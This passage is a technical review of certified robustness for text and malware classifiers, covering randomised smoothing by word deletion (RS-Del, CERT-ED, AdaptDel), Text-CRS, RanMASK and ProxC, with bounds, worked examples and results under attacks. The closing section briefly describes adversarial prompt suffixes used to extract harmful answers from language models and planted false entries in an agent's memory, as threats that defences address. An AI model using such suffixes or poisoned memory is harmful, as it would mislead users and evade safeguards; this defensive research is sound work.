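The formulas for these limits use p_A, a lower bound on the leading answer's score, and p_B, an upper bound on the runner-up's.

**Substitution.** The closest synonym of a word has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. If the lists have s entries and ε = 5/s, the radius is

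max{ log(p_A / p_B) / (2ε), −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε }.

With s = 250, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is about 115, so an attacker could replace each word of a ten-word sentence with any of that word's 11 closest synonyms without changing the prediction.

**Reordering.** The radius is

λ(p_A − p_B),

where λ grows with the size of the shuffled groups. It limits the sum of the distances that all the words move. Swapping two neighbours costs 2, and moving one word k places costs 2k, because k other words each shift by one. With λ = 50 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is 45, so the guarantee covers moving one word by up to 22 places. It doesn't cover moving the because-clause to the front of the example sentence, since ten words each move five places, a total of 50.

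The proof of this formula assumes the noise moves each position independently. In a shuffle, two words can't take the same place, so it isn't obvious that the proof applies.

**Insertion.** For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the change in the embeddings must be smaller than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, this is about 2.05.

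**Deletion.** The radius is the largest number of words δ for which

C(z, δ) ≤ p_A / p_B.

Here z is the largest number of deletions that the noise produces with probability at most p_B. For a text of 100 words, z is effectively 100, because the noise almost never deletes every word. Even a radius of one word therefore requires p_A to be at least 100 times p_B.

### What the 81.7% measures

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks. The averages for each attack were 88.0% for TextFooler, 86.9% for one that reorders words, 79.3% and 77.1% for two that insert words, and 77.1% for one that deletes words. They cover news items, product reviews and film reviews, with BERT and an LSTM as base classifiers, except that one of the insertion attacks works only on BERT.

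To get these figures, the researchers attacked ordinary classifiers and kept the altered texts that fooled them. They then gave these texts to the smoothed classifiers and counted how many got a correct, certified answer. Each certificate therefore covers small changes to a text that an attacker had already altered. The result is good evidence that the smoothed classifiers usually recover the right answer, but it doesn't show whether a certificate for the original text would have covered the attack.

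The paper also reports a 64% improvement over SAFER. SAFER scored 86.5% on TextFooler's texts, but Zhang and colleagues counted it as 0% for the other four attacks because it offers no guarantee against them. This gave it an average of 17.3%, 64 percentage points below Text-CRS. When they counted correct answers without requiring a certificate, SAFER averaged about 76%, only 5.5 points below Text-CRS.

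Some altered texts may also need a different label. GPT-3.5 judged that only 73% of the successful attacks kept a similar meaning.

On unaltered texts, average certified accuracy was 90.2% at the best noise setting for each operation, dataset and base classifier, close to the ordinary classifiers' average accuracy of 91.2%. But the program issues a certificate whenever p_A is above one half, even if the radius is almost zero, so the 90.2% doesn't measure how much an attacker could change. In the paper's plots, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

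### One deletion moves every later word

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues ask whether Text-CRS can guarantee an answer against the deletion of any one word. Suppose a text fills all n places and an attacker deletes the first word. The other n − 1 words each move forward by one place, and the filler that replaces the deleted word moves back by n − 1 places. The total is

(n − 1) + (n − 1) = 2(n − 1).

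Deleting one word from a full text of n words can require a reordering radius of 2(n − 1), which is 198 for a text of 100 words. The reordering radius is λ(p_A − p_B), and λ is at most n, so the radius for that text can't exceed 100 even if every copy produces the right answer. Since 2(n − 1) is greater than n when n > 2, the guarantee can't cover an arbitrary deletion in a full text of more than two words. The gap may be larger in practice. Zhang and colleagues' theory uses λ = n for a full shuffle, but their experimental settings use 2λ = n, which would limit the radius to 50 for a text of 100 words.

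Inserting a word at the front causes the same total shift, because the new word moves from the last place to the first and every other word moves back by one. Insertion also has to meet the limit on embeddings, which must be at least the greatest distance between any two embeddings to allow any word. Huang and colleagues calculate that the values reported for Text-CRS are too small, so the guarantee doesn't cover an arbitrary insertion, whatever the text's length. They therefore left Text-CRS out of their experiments.

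Text-CRS can still cover some deletions, because deleting the word at place j of a full text causes a total shift of only 2(n − j). In a text of 100 words, a radius close to 100 covers deletions from place 51 onwards, and a radius close to 50 covers them from place 76 onwards. The deletion radius must also be large enough.

Padding helps too, because filler tokens are identical and don't have to move. In a text of m words followed by filler, deleting the first word causes a shift of 2(m − 1), however large n is. For the ten-word example sentence in an array of 100 places, the shift is 18. With λ = 100, a lead of more than 0.18 would be enough to meet the limit on movement. Huang and colleagues calculated the worst case, a text without padding, so their conclusion is too strong for short texts in long arrays.

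The remaining coverage is harder to assess for insertion. Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 65,713 words with those of their nearest neighbours. They estimate that, at a radius of 2, the BERT classifier could withstand about 53% of random insertions from the five nearest words and about 11% from the fifty nearest. But in their model of insertion, the new word overwrites the last entry in the list, which is filler or an unrelated word. There is little reason to expect an inserted word such as "so" to have an embedding close to either, so these estimates are probably too high.

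### What a full shuffle guarantees

The proof in *Text-CRS* partly answers the objection. For insertion and deletion, the program shuffles the whole text, and a fully random shuffle produces the same copies whatever the original word order. Moving words therefore does not affect the scores, even if the total shift is 198. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to combine their two limits, but still require the shift to stay within the reordering radius.

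Without that requirement, a deletion at the front would be no harder to cover than one at the end, and only the limit on the number of deleted words would remain. Arbitrary insertions still wouldn't be covered, because the limit on embeddings would be too small.

The drawback is that the smoothed classifier can't use word order at all, so it has to give the same answer to "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". This does little harm when classifying topics or reviews. With a full shuffle, the BERT-based classifier had a certified accuracy of 91.8% on film reviews, compared with 91.5% ordinary accuracy for BERT without smoothing.

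## Randomised guarantees for edit distance

SAFER and RanMASK can't cover an added word because a ten-word text and an eleven-word text never produce the same copy. Random deletion makes each copy by deleting every word independently with the same probability p, so copies vary in length and texts of different lengths can share them. For example, "rejected because cost" can come from the example sentence, from the version with "So" in front, from the version with "panel", or from the passive.

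One research group developed this idea in three steps: *RS-Del* (2023) for detecting malicious software, *CERT-ED* (2024) for text, and *AdaptDel* (2025), which adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. Deletion alone can protect against insertions and substitutions because the proof only requires similar texts to produce similar collections of copies. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the random changes must match the attacker's. Deletion also makes the copies shorter, so they take less time to classify.

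### One added word

Suppose p is 0.9, and the base classifier answers "yes" on 98% of the copies of the example sentence and "no" on 2%. An attacker now adds "So". The program deletes "So" from 90% of the copies of the longer sentence, and what remains in those is a random copy of the original, so 98% of them still get "yes". Nothing is known about the other 10%, and in the worst case they all get "no". Therefore

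score for "yes" ≥ 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882,

score for "no" ≤ 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118.

"Yes" still wins, whatever the added word is and wherever it stands. The calculation doesn't depend on how the base classifier works.

The added word could also be "not", in which case the certificate guarantees a wrong prediction. Huang and colleagues give a similar example with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which are one substitution apart.

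Removing a word affects the scores less. Suppose the sentence with "So" scores 98% and 2%. "So" is missing from 90% of its copies, and at most 2% of all its copies get "no". The sentence without "So" therefore has a score for "no" of at most 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%.

### The general bound

Let μ_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier answers c on a copy of x. Suppose someone turns x into x̃ by deleting a words, inserting b and substituting s. The proof starts from the longest common subsequence of the two texts. Every way of deleting words from x that leaves only shared words has a counterpart for x̃ that leaves the same words. The probabilities of the two differ by a factor of p^(b−a), because the longer text needs more deletions. Copies that show any other word may get any answer. With edits counted from x to x̃, the bound in *CERT-ED* is

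p^(b−a) · (μ_c(x) − 1 + p^(a+s)) ≤ μ_c(x̃) ≤ p^(b−a) · μ_c(x) + 1 − p^(b+s).

Setting b = 1 and a = s = 0 gives the figures for "So".

Substitutions are the worst case. If an attacker substitutes r words, the leading answer can lose up to 1 − p^r and its closest rival can gain as much. With μ and μ′ for the top two scores, the answer is safe if

μ − μ′ > 2(1 − p^r).

Solving for r gives the certified radius,

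r = ⌊ log_p( (2 + μ′ − μ) / 2 ) ⌋,

which covers any mixture of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions. In practice, the program estimates the scores from a sample, so it uses a lower bound for μ and an upper bound for μ′.

With p = 0.9, μ = 0.98 and μ′ = 0.02, the expression in the brackets is 0.52, its logarithm is about 6.2, and the radius is 6. If every copy produced the right answer, the logarithm would be about 6.6 and the radius would still be 6. The radius can't exceed 6 at this deletion rate because all the changed words must be missing from more than half of the copies. With six changed words, 53% of copies meet this condition, but with seven only 48% do. A more confident classifier can't raise this limit, but a higher deletion rate can, from 3 words at 80% to 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%.

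High deletion rates make short texts hard to classify. At 90%, a copy of the ten-word example sentence keeps one word on average, and 35% of the copies are empty. "Yes" can therefore score 98% only if the base classifier also answers "yes" to an empty text. Any text of up to six words gets the same answer as the empty text, since more than half of its copies are empty.

The true radius may be larger than the certified one. Proofs for randomised smoothing usually use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the exact worst case, but Huang and colleagues found this intractable for edit distance and used a looser bound instead.

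### Original or altered text?

If the attacker can use only one type of operation, the certified radius may be much larger. The formulas in *CERT-ED* apply to the text that the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The radii below use the same scores and deletion rate as before.

| The attacker can only | Radius before rounding down | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitute | log_p( (2 + μ′ − μ) / 2 ) | 6 |
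| Delete | log_p( 1 / (1 − μ′ + μ) ) | 6 |
| Insert | log_p( 1 + μ′ − μ ) | 30 |

The radius of 30 guarantees that if an attacker made the received text by adding up to 30 words to the original, the original would have received the same answer. It doesn't guarantee that a clean text would keep its answer after 30 words were added. Getting from the received text back to the original only requires removing words, which affects the scores less than adding them.

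To certify the clean text against later changes, a tester has to swap the last two rows, so the radius is 6 for insertions and 30 for deletions. *AdaptDel* counts edits in this direction. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain that the values swap because the defender has to reverse whatever the attacker did. The direction makes no difference for substitutions alone or for all three operations together.

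### The first test, on malware

*RS-Del* tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program as a sequence of bytes and classifies it as malicious or harmless. On programs from public sources, the ordinary network was 98.9% accurate. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5% and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. With 99.9% deleted, accuracy fell to 83.7% and the median radius rose to 688 bytes. The largest radii the method can certify at these rates are 138 and 692 bytes, so the deletion rate limited the radius far more than the classifier's confidence did.

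A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the collection, but small edits can be enough to evade detection. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules on another collection and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. The smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 91% against edits large enough that an attacker could use them to evade most of those rules.

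Adjusting the decision threshold also strengthened the guarantee for malicious programs, raising their median radius to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. This is the class attackers care about, because malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless, while few people want a harmless program to look malicious. A spam filter could use the same adjustment.

### Accuracy and radius on text

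*CERT-ED* extended the *RS-Del* proof from two labels to more than two. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on texts with randomly deleted words. For each text, they used 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate its certified radius. The certificates hold with 95% confidence. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the median certified radius in words.

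| Dataset | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| Satirical news | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

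The spam classifier lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when the program deleted 95% of the words, probably because signs of spam occur throughout an email. News items average 38 words, so deleting 99% of words leaves most copies empty, and the classifier can only guess among four topics. Film reviews are about as long as the spam emails but have much smaller radii, possibly because single words often decide the verdict.

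Zargarbashi and colleagues used the CERT-ED certificate on the same kind of news items and reported how coverage falls as the number of edits grows, which a median doesn't show. The share of items with an answer that was both correct and certified was 84.7% for one edit, 75.2% for two, 60.3% for three, 38.2% for four and 14.5% for five.

### Comparison with RanMASK

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, using the same base model and deleting or masking words at equal rates. At a 90% rate, CERT-ED was more accurate on the four datasets with longer texts, and its median radius was the same or larger. RanMASK did better on news items, with 92.4% accuracy and a median radius of four words, compared with 91.7% and three words for CERT-ED. Masks preserve the text's length and the positions of the remaining words, which may help when only a few words are left. But many masks may also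 make the text harder for the base model to classify. At a 95% rate, RanMASK's accuracy on film reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while CERT-ED's was 85.6%.

Because RanMASK certifies only against substitutions, *CERT-ED* also reports certified cardinality, the number of texts that a certificate covers. The count is exact for RanMASK and a lower bound for CERT-ED. On spam at 90%, both methods have a median radius of six, but CERT-ED's median cardinality is about 15 times as large (10^38.66 versus 10^37.49).

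On satirical news, CERT-ED covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy, but that factor represents fewer than two extra inserted words. This is because, in a text of about 230 words, allowing a seventh insertion after the first six multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million.

### Results under attack

Huang and colleagues also ran five attacks on both methods at a rate of 90%, using 1,000 texts per dataset. DeepWordBug edits characters within words. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent for RanMASK, then CERT-ED.

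| Dataset | CLARE | BAE, insert only | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 77.3 / 67.9 | 79.6 / 78.1 | 45.1 / 54.4 | 48.5 / 56.1 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
| Film reviews | 85.5 / 82.3 | 81.9 / 71.1 | 52.4 / 55.3 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 45.9 / 49.9 |
| Spam | 95.4 / 95.2 | 96.0 / 94.9 | 93.5 / 94.7 | 93.9 / 95.5 | 92.1 / 94.3 |
| Unreliable news | 93.8 / 95.3 | 96.4 / 96.6 | 88.8 / 92.4 | 90.5 / 93.9 | 90.5 / 93.3 |
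| Satirical news | 91.2 / 93.2 | 91.2 / 91.7 | 74.5 / 83.3 | 80.7 / 83.5 | 80.8 / 81.8 |

Both methods were usually much more robust than an undefended classifier. TextFooler, for instance, reduced the undefended spam classifier's accuracy to 36.2%. The certificates explain only part of this improvement, since many attacks change more words than the certified radius allows.

CERT-ED did better in 19 of the 25 comparisons (the paper counts 20). The six exceptions all involve CLARE or BAE, which insert words. This is awkward because CERT-ED, unlike RanMASK, has a guarantee against insertions. Under CLARE, RanMASK's accuracy on news items was 77.3%, while CERT-ED's was only 67.9%.

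Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ten-minute limit on each attack. CERT-ED's copies are shorter, so it processes queries about three times as fast and an attacker can try more texts within the limit. CLARE averaged 8,891 queries per news item against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. On satirical news, every CLARE attack timed out for both methods, so the figures in that cell are their accuracy on unaltered texts.

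Another result supports this explanation. The researchers also tested both methods on the same altered texts, all of which had fooled an undefended classifier. On the news items altered by CLARE, RanMASK scored 90.4% and CERT-ED 90.3%, so the gap almost vanished when neither method faced more queries than the other. However, these texts were not optimised against either method, so they are a weaker test.

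In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues repeated the attacks with a limit of two hours and 3,000 queries. On film reviews, CLARE reduced RanMASK to 68.0% and CERT-ED to 67.5%, while BAE reduced RanMASK to 68.0% and CERT-ED to 69.0%. The earlier ten-minute limit had therefore made both defences look much more robust to CLARE than they were, and under BAE it had inflated RanMASK's result more than CERT-ED's. But the new test used only 200 reviews and no news items. 3,000 queries is also low for CLARE on long texts, so a longer search could probably find more failures.

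The same test included a classifier trained on small changes to its embeddings. It kept 73.5% accuracy on film reviews under CLARE, more than either smoothed classifier, but TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 10%. The smoothed classifiers had no comparable weakness against word replacement.

### Changing the deletion rate with length

A single deletion rate has to suit both short and long texts. *AdaptDel* instead sets the rate for a text of n words to

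max( p_min, 1 − k/n ),

where k is roughly how many words a copy of a long text should keep. For film reviews, p_min was 0.9 and k was 23. The program therefore deletes 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word one, which raises the ceiling on the radius from 6 words to 13.

This requires a new proof, because an inserted word changes the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate. The factor by which matching copies of the two texts differ in probability now depends on how many words remain. Huang and colleagues ask which copies the base classifier would have to get right for the altered text's score to be as low as possible, given the original's score. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value, and a simple rule gives a safe bound. The program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at radius 1,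 2, 3 and so on, and stops when it can't guarantee the answer.

A variant called AdaptDel+ uses training texts to search for the best number of words to keep in each range of text lengths. The table gives accuracy and the mean certified radius in words. CERT-ED used a rate of 90%, which was also AdaptDel's minimum.

| Dataset | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
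| Film reviews | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of over 50% in mean radius and an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in median certified cardinality. Most of the gain comes from AdaptDel+ on spam and unreliable news, where the mean radius more than doubled. Plain AdaptDel gained 14% to 32% over CERT-ED.

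The comparison also keeps CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%, which limits its radius to six words. At 95%, according to the earlier paper, CERT-ED had a median radius of ten on both spam and unreliable news, and was about one point more accurate than AdaptDel+ on each. Compared with CERT-ED at that rate, AdaptDel+ had a median cardinality between five and six orders of magnitude larger, which is about one extra word. Much of the reported gain therefore comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do.

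Neither version helped much with Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. Smoothing reduced accuracy from 69% to below 59%, and more than half of the reviews were misclassified or had no certified edits.

### What a moved clause costs

Moving the because-clause to the front of the example sentence takes ten word edits, ignoring capitals and punctuation. CERT-ED's median radius, at deletion rates up to 95%, reaches ten only for spam and unreliable news, and only at 95%. Changing to the passive takes four edits, which is within the median radius at 90% for spam and both kinds of fake news, but not for news topics or film reviews.

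The proof covers more moved text than the radius indicates. If the program deletes all five words of the clause, the clause's original position has no effect on the resulting copy. The original and the reordered text therefore share at least p⁵ of their copies, just as they would after five substitutions. In the general bound, five deletions and five insertions give a + s = b + s = 5. A text with a certified radius of five is therefore also safe against moving any five-word phrase any distance. At a deletion rate of 90%, at least half of the texts in the spam, unreliable news and satirical news datasets meet this condition. *CERT-ED* reports only radii, so its results don't include this extra coverage.

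Capitals and punctuation reduce the benefit. CERT-ED treats "The" and "the" as different words, and likewise "proposal" and "proposal." with a full stop. With these two changes, the move counts the same as seven substitutions, one more than the ceiling at 90%. At 95%, the median radius is large enough on the same three datasets. But at that rate the smoothed classifier gives all texts of up to 13 words the same answer, so the guarantee would be useful only if the example sentence were part of a longer text.

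A paraphrase that changes several words in every sentence of an article would still exceed these radii. One option is to count edits in larger units. Huang and colleagues show in *RS-Del* that the proof also works when each unit is a chunk, such as a machine instruction instead of a byte. If each unit were a sentence, rewriting a sentence would count as one substitution, whether the writer used the passive, moved a clause or replaced every word. But the guarantee would also cover replacing a sentence with its opposite, so it would suit only tasks where the answer doesn't depend on just a few sentences. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* tested only words as units.

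### Reducing the cost

Each certificate in *CERT-ED* takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. On a single A100 data-centre graphics processor, this took from 2.4 seconds for a news item to 5.8 seconds for a satirical article. RanMASK took 4.0 to 17.8 seconds. AdaptDel took 2.1 to 4.1 seconds on its four datasets, and AdaptDel+ needed a further 8 to 12 hours per dataset to choose its deletion rates. LipsLev needs only one run per text, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, but it works only for small convolutional networks.

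Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, computes the full certificate for a few hundred unlabelled texts in advance. It then sets a threshold for the base classifier's score on a single shortened copy, so that texts without a certificate seldom pass. For a new text, checking this score takes one classifier run instead of about 2,000, although choosing the label still takes 50.

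The resulting guarantee is an average over future texts. At most 5% of them should both pass the check and have an answer that an attacker has changed, but any text that passes may be one of them. ProxC also approves fewer texts than the full certificate. On news items, 66.3% had a correct and approved answer for one insertion and 43.6% for two, compared with 84.7% and 75.2% for the full certificate. ProxC may be acceptable for checking a large dataset but is less suitable when a single wrong answer would have serious consequences.

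### Uses with large language models

The proof for random deletion uses only the base classifier's answers, so in principle it also works for a large language model that answers "yes" or "no" through a paid interface. In practice, five thousand calls per prompt would be expensive, and a model that hasn't trained on texts with nine-tenths of the words missing would probably classify them badly. The method is even harder to apply to free-form answers, because there is no fixed set of labels to count.

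Related methods for language models protect against other changes. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. It is meant to disrupt adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to a prompt to get a harmful answer. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) offers a certificate for inputs that combine text with continuous data. Its method randomly corrupts the tokens of a suffix and assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of them, a much narrower threat model than edit distance.

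*SMSR* (2026) adapts the argument behind RanMASK to the stored memory of a language-model agent, where an attacker may have planted false entries. The budget is the number of entries the attacker controls among those the agent might retrieve, so rewording a planted entry doesn't use any more of it.
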